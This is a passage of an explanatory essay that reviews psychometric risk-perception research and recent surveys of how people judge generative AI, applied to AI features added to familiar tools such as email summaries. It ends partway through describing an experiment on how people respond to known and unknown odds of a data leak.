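# How people judge the risks of AI features added to familiar tools

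## How people judge risk

An embedded AI feature is an AI function that a company adds to a product people already use for something else. For example, someone who has used the same email program for ten years might find, after an update, a two-line summary above each message, without having asked for it. Generative AI writes these summaries. It produces new text, images or sound, whereas other AI, such as a spam filter, sorts, ranks or recognises.

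A user whose email program adds AI summaries can't answer some ordinary questions about them. The user doesn't know whether the program writes the summaries on the user's own machine or sends the messages to the vendor. If it sends them, the user doesn't know how long the vendor keeps the messages or whether it may train later models on them. The user also doesn't know how often a summary leaves out the one sentence that mattered, or whether turning summaries off also stops the processing behind them. The vendor could answer some of these questions, but probably nobody has measured the error rate for one person's mail.

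Research on risk perception starts by distinguishing perceived risk, meaning how dangerous something seems to a person, from measured harm, such as the number of deaths or the money lost in a year. The field began in the 1970s, largely because of the dispute over nuclear power, so its classic studies concern reactors, pesticides and motorcycles. Mistakes by software features such as email summaries rarely kill anyone, so the findings apply to them only with some care.

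### Starr and the risks people choose

In 1969 the American engineer Chauncey Starr used historical statistics to study how safe is safe enough. He assumed that society had already reached, by trial and error, a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of each activity, so the risks people accept could be inferred from data on existing activities. According to *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, he concluded that acceptable risk grows with about the third power of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit may carry about eight times the risk. He also concluded that the public accepts risks from voluntary activities, such as skiing, about 1,000 times greater than those it tolerates from involuntary hazards, such as food preservatives, that bring the same benefit.

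Software vendors can make a feature opt-in, so it stays off until the user turns it on, or opt-out, so it runs until the user turns it off. If Starr was right, users should tolerate the same email summary much more if it is opt-in. His factor of 1,000 came from data on deaths, though, and should not be expected to hold for software features.

Starr's idea of voluntary risk was loose, however. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg (2002), in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, called Starr's article a "good bad" paper, one whose obvious faults provoked others into doing better. Starr classed sailing one's own boat as voluntary and travelling on a car ferry as involuntary, yet nobody forces a passenger onto a ferry. Email users are in much the same position. They chose the program and can leave it, though they would have to move ten years of messages, but they had no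 say in what the vendor later built into it.

### The psychometric method

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues doubted that statistics could reveal which risks people find acceptable, so in 1978 they asked people directly. Their 76 participants came from the League of Women Voters in Oregon, a civic organisation, and included members' husbands. Their technique, which psychologists call the psychometric method, became standard in the field.

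One study used a list of 30 potentially hazardous activities and technologies, from bicycles, vaccinations and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. Some participants judged only the benefits of each item to society, and others judged only the risk of dying from it. They ranked the items, gave the lowest a 10 and scaled the rest against it, so a risk rating of 20 meant twice as risky as the least risky item. The instructions described this as "a difficult, if not impossible, task".

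All participants then judged whether each risk was acceptable as it stood, too high, or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor. Dividing the perceived risk by that factor gives the acceptable level. In a later run of the study, motor vehicles scored 50 for risk and participants wanted them 7.9 times safer, so the acceptable level was about 6.3.

Finally, participants rated every hazard on nine seven-point scales. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the study with nearly the same wording, and its average ratings for three of the hazards show what the data look like.

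| Scale (what a 7 means) | Bicycles | Food preservatives | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 1.8 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Harm comes later | 3.1 | 5.5 | 4.4 |
| Unknown to the people exposed | 2.2 | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| Unknown to science | 2.3 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| Controllable by skill or care | 5.4 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| Old and familiar | 6.4 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| Kills many people at once | 2.3 | 2.9 | 6.0 |
| Dreaded at gut level | 1.6 | 2.4 | 5.3 |
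| Certain to be fatal if it goes wrong | 3.4 | 3.0 | 5.7 |

Of the items in the table, food preservatives are most like an embedded AI feature, because manufacturers add them to products people already buy. Participants thought that the harm from preservatives was delayed and that the people exposed to it were poorly informed, but they felt little dread. They rated the overall risk of preservatives at 17, compared with 20 for bicycles and 64 for nuclear power.

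Nine scales are too many to consider at once, and several overlap. Factor analysis, a statistical technique, finds groups of ratings that rise and fall together across the hazards and replaces each group with a single underlying score, called a factor. This reduces the nine numbers for each hazard to two or three.

Research in 1978 described how people see risks using two factors, now called dread and unknown risk. As the terms are now used, dread is higher when people cannot control a risk, did not choose it, and expect severe or catastrophic results. Unknown risk is higher when a risk is new, its effects are delayed or impossible to observe, and neither the public nor scientists understand it well.

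The 1978 answers supported Starr only in part. Participants wanted more safety in half of all their judgements and called the present risk acceptable in 40 per cent. Perceived risk was only weakly related to perceived benefit. The level of risk people found acceptable did rise with benefit, as Starr had said, but the correlation was only 0.42 among people who had rated risks first and 0.31 among those who had rated benefits first. Voluntariness had a correlation of just 0.08 with perceived risk, compared with 0.64 for dread. After reviewing this and later questionnaire studies, Slovic and colleagues concluded that familiarity, control, catastrophic potential, fairness and knowledge also affect which risks people accept.

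I think that does not refute Starr, because people also tend to understand and control the hazards they choose.

Skiers choose their risk, but they also know the slope and steer their own skis. With thirty hazards on the list, the researchers could not separate choice from the traits that usually come with it, such as familiarity and control.

The same group also studied what people mean by "risk". For *Rating the Risks*, they asked students, members of a business club and professional risk assessors, as well as the League, to rate the 30 hazards. The experts' ratings followed yearly deaths so closely that "risky" seemed to mean little else to them. Lay ratings followed deaths only moderately. The League members and the students rated nuclear power the riskiest, although it kills few people in an ordinary year, and almost 40 per cent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from it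 in a disastrous year. Ratings of dread and lethality, together with people's own estimates of deaths, predicted lay judgements of risk almost perfectly.

Sjöberg objected to the comparison with experts because the experts were few, and they were general risk assessors who rated hazards well outside any one person's competence. When he and others studied specialists, such as nuclear waste experts, their judgements had much the same structure as the public's. The specialists rated the risks lower, but mainly the risks they were responsible for. A vendor's engineers may therefore not judge an AI feature more soberly than its users do.

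### Slovic's map and accidents as signals

Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), an article in *Science*, made famous a map that places hazards by two factors, dread and unknown risk. Nuclear reactors, radioactive waste and DNA technology score high on both. Microwave ovens and water chlorination are unknown but not dreaded, dams and commercial aviation are dreaded but well known, and bicycles and power mowers are neither dreaded nor unknown. A hazard's place on the map predicts how risky lay people think it is and how strictly they want government to regulate it. Most of this predictive power comes from dread.

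In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident killed nobody at the time, and experts expected few if any later cancers, yet it brought stricter regulation and reduced the operation of reactors worldwide. Slovic and his colleagues also argued that people had treated the accident as a signal of how badly the industry understood its own technology.

Slovic and colleagues ran two studies of how people react to accidents. In the first, 21 women rated ten invented accidents. The grief they attributed to each accident depended on the number of deaths, but the worry it caused and the effort they wanted spent on preventing another depended on how much they learned from it about the hazard. People learn little from a bus skidding on ice, but a steering fault in a new car model is evidence about every car of that model. In the second study, 78 students considered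 accidents that killed one or two people in each of 30 hazards, and rated how far each accident served as a warning to society. This rating, called signal value, correlated at 0.58 with the dread factor, 0.71 with the unknown factor and 0.92 with the two combined.

Those correlations come from averaged ratings of hypothetical deaths, but unknown risk counted for more here than dread. This matters for software, where dread in the old sense is mostly absent. An AI summary is new and its workings are hidden from the user, so by Slovic's reasoning, one embarrassing mistake should make people worry about others they have not caught.

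### The study repeated

In August 2013 Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited 83 Americans through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the 75 who appeared to have read the instructions. They reused the 1978 list of 30 hazards, which included nothing digital; later surveys compared AI with familiar digital dangers. Participants ranked the risks in much the same order as people had 35 years earlier (the rank correlation was 0.83), but they rated the current level of risk acceptable in 66 per cent of their judgements, up from 40 per cent.

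Dread and unknown risk appeared again, but unknown risk accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in the ratings in 2013, down from 59 per cent in 1978, while dread's share rose from 21 to 37 per cent. The makeup of dread also changed. A loading, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how closely a scale follows a factor. The loading of involuntariness on dread rose from 0.03 to 0.65, and that of controllability went from −0.24 to −0.88, so hazards that people felt unable to control were now mostly the hazards they dreaded.

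Involuntariness and lack of control seem to belong with dread more often than the 1978 study alone suggested. Fox-Glassman and Weber pointed out that Slovic's group had already found both traits within dread in 1985, using other sets of hazards and scales. They did not conclude that Americans have come to care more about choice and control, because neither the 1978 study nor their own had enough participants to compare the two sets of factors statistically.

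Across the 30 hazards, people rated the better-known ones as riskier, which doesn't fit well with the idea that people fear the unknown. Handguns, smoking and motor vehicles, for example, are all familiar causes of death. Newness did raise perceived risk once the researchers held the other scales constant, but in the same calculation so did being controllable, which is hard to believe. Fitting nine overlapping scales to 30 hazards will produce some odd coefficients, so I would not rely on any one of them.

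 The question put to participants, about the risk of dying, also favours hazards with a known death toll.

In a more recent study, *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026), from the State University of New York at Buffalo, Americans rated four risks on the nine measures: the COVID-19 pandemic, the COVID-19 vaccines, the mpox outbreak and the mpox vaccines. For all four risks, catastrophic impact, gut-level dread and fatal consequences grouped together, as did the measures of the public's and scientists' ignorance. For two of the four, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor, again separate from dread.

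The result covers only four disease-related risks, but it suggests that people can resent having no choice about something without finding it terrifying or mysterious. Researchers studying embedded AI features therefore have reason to ask about choice and control separately, rather than rely on a general dread score to capture them.

### Averages and individuals

Nearly all of these studies average participants' ratings before analysing them. Sjöberg (2000), in *Factors in Risk Perception*, estimated that the model explains only about 20 per cent of the variation in unaveraged ratings, whereas the original analyses had suggested 60 per cent or more.

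An invented example shows how averaging can raise the share of variance a model explains. Suppose that differences between hazards that everyone perceives alike contribute 1 unit of variance to the ratings, and personal quirks contribute 4. A model that captures the shared part perfectly then explains 1/(1 + 4), or 20 per cent, of the variance in individual ratings. Averaging the ratings of 75 people largely cancels the quirks, reducing their variance to 4/75, or about 0.05. The same model then explains 1/(1 + 0.05), or 95 per cent, of the variance in the averages, although it predicts each person's ratings no better than before.

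Slovic and colleagues reanalyzed the answers of 95 lay people to see whether, for each hazard, those who rated it as more dreaded or less voluntary also rated it as riskier. For most of the scales, the link nearly disappeared. Voluntariness had a correlation with risk as strong as 0.3 for only one of the 30 hazards, pesticides. Dread had a correlation of at least 0.2 for 13 hazards, and severity did for 22. They called this "modest support" for applying the theory to individuals, and noted that careless answers and personal habits in using a scale would hide some real connections.

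Researchers who stopped averaging ratings across people had usually also switched from comparing hazards to comparing people, so it was unclear which change had weakened the model. *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm* (Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2007) used a survey in Santiago, Chile, to separate the two changes and found that both weakened it by similar amounts. Some researchers dispute that the model fails for individuals, and *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) reports that it explains more of single participants' judgments than earlier work had led researchers to expect. On present evidence, the map is a decent guide to which hazards will alarm a population, but not to who in that population will be alarmed. A vendor that turns a feature on for everyone will therefore face the full range of opinion about it.

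Sjöberg also doubted that dread causes perceived risk. Correlations do not establish this, and he thought it more likely that people dread what they already consider risky. He also found that people usually rate a risk as smaller for themselves than for others, especially when they feel in control. In a 1999 survey of a representative sample of Swedes, respondents thought the risks of information technology mainly affected other people, and Sjöberg took this to mean that they believed they could protect themselves. An AI feature that users didn't ask for and have to go through three menus to turn off may weaken that belief.

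### Ambiguity, feeling, trust, publicity and defaults

The psychometric map describes hazards. Five further ideas concern the people who judge them and the circumstances in which they do it.

A risk is ambiguous when a bad outcome is possible but its probability is unknown. Ambiguity aversion is the tendency to prefer known odds to unknown odds, even when the expected result is the same. The American economist Daniel Ellsberg gave the standard illustration in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture, and a player wins a prize by drawing a chosen colour. Many people prefer the first urn whether the winning colour is red or black. No estimate of the mixture can justify both preferences, since red and black cannot each make up less than half of the second urn. *Risk within Reason* describes this aversion as a fault of whole societies,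 which give too much weight to risks that are hard to estimate, such as those of frontier technologies. The email user has more reason to be wary of unknown odds than someone choosing between the urns, because the vendor may well know the odds and have reasons not to publish them. A later experiment applied the idea to data leaks.

The affect heuristic is the habit of judging risk by feeling. Someone who likes a technology tends to think it both useful and safe, and someone who dislikes it tends to think it useless and dangerous. The 1978 and 2013 studies found no such link between risk and benefit, but different people rated the two, so the studies could hardly have found one. Slovic and colleagues describe a 1983 study that looked at individuals. One group, which its researchers called polarised, saw highly beneficial things as low in risk and vice versa. Other participants weighed risk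 against benefit, so the heuristic does not describe everybody.

Trust asymmetry is the claim that trust is lost faster than it is gained. Slovic and two colleagues made the claim in 1991, but according to Sjöberg their evidence recorded students' common-sense beliefs about trust, not how trust fell and recovered. He also found that trust usually explains only about 10 per cent of the variation in perceived risk. The claim may still be true, but a case in which a vendor loses its users' trust overnight does not prove it unless someone also measures how long the trust takes to return.

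Social amplification is the process by which media, experts and other users make a risk seem larger or smaller than its direct harm suggests. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) borrowed the term from communications engineering in *The Social Amplification of Risk*. News of an accident passes through "stations" such as scientists, journalists, campaigners and friends, and each station drops some of the message, strengthens some of it and adds its own meanings. Three Mile Island is their example of a risk made larger. Risks can also be made to seem smaller, as with indoor radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses and is a serious hazard that the public largely ignores. They thought amplification was more than distortion, because public alarm can reflect harms that a count of deaths leaves out, such as a loss of confidence in institutions. They offered a framework for research and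 said that no theory could yet predict which risks would be amplified.

A default is the setting that applies if the user does nothing, and the default effect is people's tendency to keep it even when changing it would take only a few seconds. Some people never notice they have a choice. Others put off changing the setting, assume the default is the vendor's recommendation, or feel that a mistake caused by changing it would be worse than one caused by leaving it alone. None of these people has accepted the risk in the sense Starr meant when he wrote about skiers. A vendor's count of people using an opt-out email summary therefore includes people who have never opened the settings page.

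## Surveys that place AI among familiar digital dangers

Researchers can therefore learn little about how risky people think AI is by counting users, so they have to ask them. Psychologists in Italy had workers rate generative AI alongside dangers such as phishing and malware. A team in the United States asked people what could go wrong with a chatbot, and a team in Germany collected opinions on 71 things that AI might do within ten years.

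### Generative AI beside phishing and malware

Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025) applied the psychometric method to seven digital hazards in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*. In April 2025 they recruited 300 Italian workers, 156 in IT and 144 in other sectors, through Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in research. About 70 per cent of the workers were men.

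Participants read a short description of each hazard, gave it an overall risk score from 1 to 7 and rated it on nine seven-point scales much like those used in 1978. The researchers averaged five of the scales into a dread score: how uncontrollable the harm is, how many people it threatens, how terrifying it is, how often it kills and how involuntary it is. The other four made up the unknown-risk score: how delayed and how new the risk is, and how little workers and experts know about it.

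| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread | Unknown risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of passwords and bank details | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Browsing the internet | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI scored highest for unknown risk, by almost a full point. It ranked fourth for dread, though the dread scores for all the hazards except browsing were within half a point of one another. It ranked second lowest for overall risk, and participants disagreed about it more than about any other hazard. So these workers considered generative AI poorly understood but not especially dangerous.

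Individual ratings fit this. People who dreaded generative AI more also rated it as riskier (a correlation of 0.47), but those who found it more unknown did not (−0.05). People who found malware or password theft more unknown rated it as slightly less risky. Similarly, Fox-Glassman and Weber had found that the better-known of their 30 hazards seemed riskier.

The descriptions participants read probably helped AI's overall score. Those of phishing, identity theft and password theft mentioned cybercriminals, and the one for malware mentioned damage to a computer. Generative AI was described as a technology that makes original text, images and videos, with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and DALL-E as examples and no mention of harm. The wording cannot be the whole explanation, because sharing information on social media was described just as neutrally and scored 5.35. But participants were in effect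 comparing a tool with several crimes. It would have been fairer to compare generative AI with email, or phishing with fraud committed using AI.

Carbone and colleagues then ran a cluster analysis, which groups people with similar ratings. They settled on four groups and named each one.

| Profile | Share of sample | Work in IT | Dread of AI | Unknown risk of AI | Unknown risk of password theft | Own security expertise (1–7) | Careful habits (1–5) |
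|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilant Realists | 12% | 78% | 4.67 | 4.07 | 2.03 | 4.89 | 4.13 |
| Under-concerned Optimists | 32% | 57% | 4.12 | 4.42 | 2.41 | 4.60 | 4.02 |
| Anxious & Uncertain | 25% | 46% | 4.95 | 4.79 | 3.10 | 4.12 | 3.84 |
| Concerned Bystanders | 30% | 41% | 4.10 | 4.52 | 3.60 | 3.81 | 3.53 |

The Vigilant Realists consider digital threats serious but feel they understand them. They report the most careful habits, such as checking where a link leads before clicking. The Under-concerned Optimists behave almost as carefully but dread the threats much less. The Anxious & Uncertain dread them most. The Concerned Bystanders do the least to protect themselves and, despite their name, dread AI no more than the Optimists do.

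Every profile rated generative AI the least known of the seven hazards. The Realists scored password theft at 2.03 for unknown risk, about as familiar as anything in the study, and generative AI at 4.07. The gap between the most and least knowledgeable profiles was 1.57 points for password theft and 0.72 for AI. Knowing more about older threats seems to have given people little confidence that they understood AI.

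The boundaries between the four profiles are weak. Their silhouette width, a standard measure of whether people lie closer to their own group than to the next one, was 0.10. The scale runs from −1 to 1, and values near 0 mean that the groups overlap. The researchers also describe the Anxious & Uncertain as having the highest unknown-risk scores, but in their own figures the Bystanders scored higher for four of the seven hazards. It makes more sense to treat the workers' opinions as a continuous spread than to divide the workers into four types. Laus Informatica, an Italian IT company, paid for the study and employs one of the researchers.

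Both IT workers and others thought they were less at risk from cybersecurity threats than people of the same age and skill. On a scale from −2 (much less at risk) to 2 (much more), IT workers averaged −1.12 and the rest −0.56. Sjöberg had found the same belief among Swedes asked about information technology in 1999. The Italian question covered cybersecurity in general, though, so the answers don't show whether people feel equally safe with AI.

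### The failures people notice

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) asked people how generative AI goes wrong, which comes closer to showing what they fail to understand than a high score for unknown risk does. The Carnegie Mellon University team wrote 24 scenarios about an invented chatbot, Waso, so that opinions of ChatGPT or other real products would not affect the answers. Two scenarios illustrated each of 12 failure modes, meaning recurring ways in which an AI system, its makers or its users cause harm. The failure modes ranged from invented facts and biased data to malicious use.

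Many of the scenarios come from reported incidents. In one, the user asks for nut-free recipes for a friend with an allergy, and Waso suggests one containing a cereal with nuts. In another, Waso tells a homeowner that the fence may move two feet into the neighbour's land, citing a law that does not exist. In a third, the user asks for ideas for a long weekend, and Waso suggests a trip because the user has not taken one for months, which is true but not something the user has recently mentioned to it. Eight experts in responsible AI checked whether the scenarios represented the intended failures. They agreed on 21 of the 24, and after further discussion the team moved two of the others to a different category.

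In August 2025 the team recruited 960 people in the United States through Prolific. Each read one scenario. Half saw only the opening situation, such as the request for a recipe, and described something that could go wrong. The other half also read what did go wrong, and judged how likely something similar was in real life. Everyone then described a possible consequence. About 20 people saw each of the 48 versions.

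The people who had to imagine a failure mostly thought of bad answers. Poor output, such as text that sounds robotic, came up in 27.8 per cent of responses, and invented facts came up in 26.7 per cent. Before seeing any scenario, participants had explained their opinion of what generative AI can do, and 15.3 per cent of those answers mentioned invented facts and 10.5 per cent mentioned poor output. In both sets of answers, people rarely mentioned malicious use, how developers collect and use data, or developers' silence about what a system cannot do.

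Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to what people encounter in daily use. A user can check a false date or an ugly paragraph on the screen but can't see where the training text came from or what the company keeps. People who did not use generative AI raised data collection more often than users did. One non-user objected that it was "built on the theft of intellectual properties".

The survey answers are weaker evidence of ignorance than they first appear. Participants had to name something that could go wrong, and a person thinking about a friend with a nut allergy will naturally answer that the recipe might contain nuts. The same person may also know that chatbot companies store conversations. The answers show what comes to mind, which matters a good deal for how people judge a feature in the moment, but finding out what people know would take a separate question. A few answers did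 show misconceptions, such as one participant's description of AI as unbiased and based on facts.

Judgements of likelihood followed a different order. Participants thought failures in how people use AI the most likely. Everyone who read about students using Waso to write essays they were meant to write themselves rated this very likely, but only one person thought Waso very likely to answer a request for a summary with gibberish. Li and colleagues suggest that news reports made the misuse familiar. Participants also thought most of the consequences they described were likely, though physical injury less so. An earlier survey by Tolsdorf and colleagues, which asked about chatbot risks without telling a story about each, found that people considered most of them unlikely. A concrete story, including one from a vendor or a journalist, seems to make a risk feel more probable.

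The setting affected which dangers people named more than the kind of failure did. Two of the scenarios illustrate the same weakness, poor common-sense reasoning. In one, Waso tells someone writing a quiz that no African country's name begins with K, and participants worried about false beliefs and lost trust. In the other, about a nut allergy, they worried about bodily injury. People named much the same dangers whether or not they had read about the failure, so the situation alone was enough to suggest them.

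When asked who should deal with the harms of generative AI, 48.9 per cent of respondents named governments or regulators and 46.7 per cent named AI companies. One respondent's reason for naming the companies was that they had built it. Respondents could name more than one party, and 29.5 per cent thought several should share the task. Only 11.6 per cent named users, and 7.1 per cent named the general public. Those who named users mostly said that users should check answers and not rely on AI too much. Some respondents added that users need help with this, such as a notice about possible harms.

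These participants were unusually keen on the technology. The invitation mentioned generative AI, and 93 per cent of participants already used it. About 85 per cent had used ChatGPT, compared with 34 per cent of American adults in a Pew Research Center survey. When they explained their opinion of its abilities, 54.8 per cent had only good things to say. A sample of people who avoid AI might well have mentioned data collection more often. Meta, which sells its own AI features, paid for part of the research.

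### How the German public weighs risk against benefit

The Italian and American surveys do not show how much a perceived risk counts against a benefit that people want. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) at RWTH Aachen University studied this question in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, surveying 1,100 people in Germany chosen to match the population in age, gender, education and region. They wrote 71 short statements about what AI will do in ten years, from "supports me as a helper in my tasks" to "destroys humanity".

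Each participant rated 15 randomly chosen statements on six-point scales, judging whether what each described will happen, how much personal risk it carries, how useful it is and whether it is positive or negative overall. The researchers called the overall rating "value" and converted all the scores to a range from −100 to +100. The same team also put the statements to 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany, and reported the results in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025).

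According to Petrova (2026), in *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future*, an article for the psychology news site PsyPost, the team gathered the data in early 2023. ChatGPT had then been public for a few months. The journal version of the comparison, *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026), appeared more than three years after the data were gathered.

| Average over all statements | Public | Experts |
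|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| Risk | 34.7 | 19.3 |
| Benefit | −5.2 | 15.3 |
| Value | −19.7 | −4.0 |

The public thought it most likely that AI would drive cars (68.9) and least likely that it would help people have better relationships (−46.3). Of the 71 statements, people valued "AI improves our health" most (23.8) and "criminals misuse AI" least (−66.1). Only 16 statements had a positive value.

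To find out how people combine risk and benefit, the researchers averaged each person's scores over the 15 statements and fitted an equation that predicts the person's value score from the risk and benefit scores. This is a regression. For the public, in points on the same scale, it gives:

value = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit

If two people find AI equally useful but one rates its risk 10 points higher, the equation predicts a value score 3.6 points lower for that person. Rating the benefit 10 points higher would raise the score by 7 points. Risk therefore has about half the weight of benefit (0.361/0.703 = 0.51). The equation accounts for 82 per cent of the variation in value scores among members of the public.

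For the experts it is:

value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

Here risk has less than a third as much weight as benefit, and the fit is looser, at 55 per cent. The researchers conclude that experts and the public differ in how much risk and benefit they see and in how they weigh the two.

The public seems to rate value lower than the experts do because it sees more risk and, above all, less benefit. Differences in how the two groups weight risk and benefit explain almost none of the gap in the averages. Putting the public's average risk and benefit into the experts' equation gives −10.1 − 6.8 − 3.2 = −20.1, close to the public's actual average of −19.7. At the public's own weights, the difference in perceived risk accounts for 5.6 points of value and the difference in perceived benefit for 14.4. Someone who dislikes an AI feature may therefore doubt that it is useful more than they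 fear it.

The figure of one half also applies only to comparisons between people. When Brauner and colleagues averaged the public's scores for each of the 71 statements and compared the statements, the weights were −0.490 for risk and 0.672 for benefit, so risk had almost three quarters of the weight of benefit. The three-quarters figure would be the better guide for a vendor choosing between two features, because the vendor is comparing features rather than people.

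Neither equation shows that perceived risk causes a low opinion. Participants gave all their scores for a statement together, and the whole questionnaire took about ten minutes. "Useful" and "positive" are nearly the same question, and their scores correlated at 0.87 across the public. People who rated AI as riskier also tended to rate it as less useful (−0.64), as the affect heuristic would predict. This link was weaker among the experts (−0.30), who seem better able to see a technology as both useful and risky, or at least more willing to say so.

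The risk scale is hard to interpret. The public gave AI that destroys humanity a risk rating of 42.3 and AI that supervises our private life a rating of 67.1. These ratings make sense only if people factored in how likely each event was, although the survey asked about likelihood separately.

The expert results also call for some caution. The researchers recruited the experts through their own contacts, published email addresses and word of mouth. The experts' median age was 36.5, 93 of the 119 were men, and 11 reported only basic knowledge of AI. They worked in the field they were judging, and Sjöberg had found that specialists rate the risks they are responsible for lower than other people do. Only about 25 experts judged each statement, compared with about 230 members of the public, so the experts' score for any one statement is rough.

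### What respondents mean by "AI"

The German statements referred simply to "AI", which people understand differently. In a British survey by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019), which Brauner and colleagues cite, about half the respondents could give a plausible definition of AI, and a quarter associated it mainly with robots.

Second Raven's *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, an article in a research firm's newsletter, began with two polls from 2025 that seem to disagree. Ipsos found that Americans were almost evenly split on whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, 42 per cent to 41. Pew found that 50 per cent of Americans were concerned about AI and 10 per cent were excited. On 30 October 2025 the firm asked 500 American adults, matched to the census, the Ipsos question, and had an AI interviewer ask what they had pictured. Most had pictured tools like ChatGPT or Gemini.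 Others had pictured virtual assistants, search algorithms, fitness trackers or medical tools, and some had pictured a future AI unlike anything they used.

Overall, 50 per cent agreed that the benefits were greater and 20 per cent disagreed. Most people had considered only what AI did for them personally, and 62 per cent of them agreed while 10 per cent disagreed. The other 36 per cent had also considered effects on society, such as lost jobs and surveillance, and 31 per cent of them agreed while 39 per cent disagreed.

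Second Raven attributes the difference entirely to what people had in mind when they answered. Its survey can't establish that, because the firm didn't assign anyone to think about jobs or their own convenience. People who already disliked AI may have brought up society to explain why, especially since the interviewer asked for their thoughts after they had answered. An experiment that told half of the respondents what to consider would show whether the firm's explanation is right. The result is still a reason not to treat a favorable poll as approval of any particular feature.

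### AI inside a familiar product

None of the surveys covered AI that a company had added to something people already used. The Italian description came closest because it mentioned Gemini and Copilot, which are names for both chatbots and features in Google's and Microsoft's email and office programs. Participants could have had either in mind. Waso was a separate chatbot that the user chose to consult, except in one scenario where it was a game.

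The product around an AI feature could change people's judgement of that feature in either direction. Italian workers rated browsing the internet at 3.15 for unknown risk and generative AI at 4.50. Someone whose browser gains an AI assistant might judge the assistant as part of the browser and feel that they know it, or might feel that a browser they understood has become strange. Ratings of generative AI in general cannot predict which reaction people will have.

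The dread score may also hide how people feel about a feature they did not choose. Carbone and colleagues averaged the ratings for involuntariness and lack of control into it, but in the Buffalo study these ratings sometimes formed a separate factor. A survey could test this by describing the same email summary to two groups, as opt-in for one and opt-out for the other, and reporting involuntariness and lack of control separately from dread.

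The Carnegie Mellon results seem likely to carry over in one respect. If the situation suggests the danger, people's opinions of email summaries will depend on the message being summarized. Leaving out a sentence could do real harm if the message is from a hospital, but would only be a nuisance in a newsletter. It is less clear how much people would think about data. Waso's remark about the missing trip was unsettling because the user had not recently mentioned it, but an assistant in an email program could work it out from ten years of booking confirmations. Users might think of data sooner when the messages are their own, or they might think of it no more than the Americans did and notice only the quality of the summary.

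The German survey contains statements about both sides of such an assistant.

| In ten years, AI … | Public: risk | Public: benefit | Public: value | Experts: risk | Experts: benefit | Experts: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| supports me as a helper in my tasks | 2.3 | 29.4 | 17.6 | −34.5 | 75.9 | 59.8 |
| explains its decisions | 11.3 | 15.9 | 5.6 | −50.8 | 54.0 | 52.4 |
| controls what messages we receive | 56.4 | −18.2 | −40.7 | 65.0 | 10.0 | −40.0 |
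| knows my secrets | 46.0 | −35.4 | −45.7 | 41.7 | −13.9 | −50.0 |
| knows everything about me | 60.8 | −22.0 | −47.0 | 74.4 | 9.0 | −62.8 |

A program that drafts replies and sorts the inbox has to read private messages to do so. Poll respondents will approve of the software or be alarmed by it depending on whether the question mentions the help or the reading. The experts were far more enthusiastic than the public about AI as a helper, but they rated AI that knows everything about them as riskier than the public did (74.4 against 60.8) and liked the idea even less.

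## An experiment on known and unknown odds of a data leak

The Italian workers had nothing at stake when they rated generative AI as poorly understood. People may treat an unknown risk differently when they have to choose between a useful service and protecting their own data. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) gave 610 people this choice, using small amounts of real money, to test whether the threat of a data leak discourages people more when they aren't told its exact probability.

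### Two baskets

The participants came from CloudResearch Connect, an online marketplace for paid research tasks. They gave their age, gender and income range, and answered questions that measured how patient, cautious and generous they were. They earned coins, worth two cents each, on top of a fixed $3.25.

Each participant then chose one of two baskets in a fictional online shop. The standard basket paid 20 coins. The other, supposedly personalised by an AI system, paid 35, but to get it participants had to click to submit three pieces of their own data, which were shown on the screen.

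Next, participants could buy a product worth 150 coins to them from a seller that used an algorithm to set prices. The algorithm normally charged 100 coins, but it charged 130 if a participant's data had leaked to the seller. A leak cost the participant 30 coins, or 60 cents.

The researchers told half of the participants that the probability of a leak was 30 per cent, and the other half only that it was between 10 and 50 per cent. Within each half, some people submitted preference data (the measures of patience, caution and generosity) and others submitted demographic data (gender, age and income range). A neutral group also submitted demographic data but faced no risk of a leak. Instead, using the AI entered them in a lottery with the same odds, and those drawn paid a 30-coin surcharge. Since the leak and the lottery cost the same, any difference between the groups should reflect how people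 feel about leaks rather than about losing money.

With known odds, the AI basket is worth, on average:

35 − 0.3 × 30 = 26 coins

With unknown odds, someone who fears the worst and assumes 50 per cent gets:

35 − 0.5 × 30 = 20 coins

That equals the standard basket, so even the most pessimistic belief gives no financial reason to refuse the AI.

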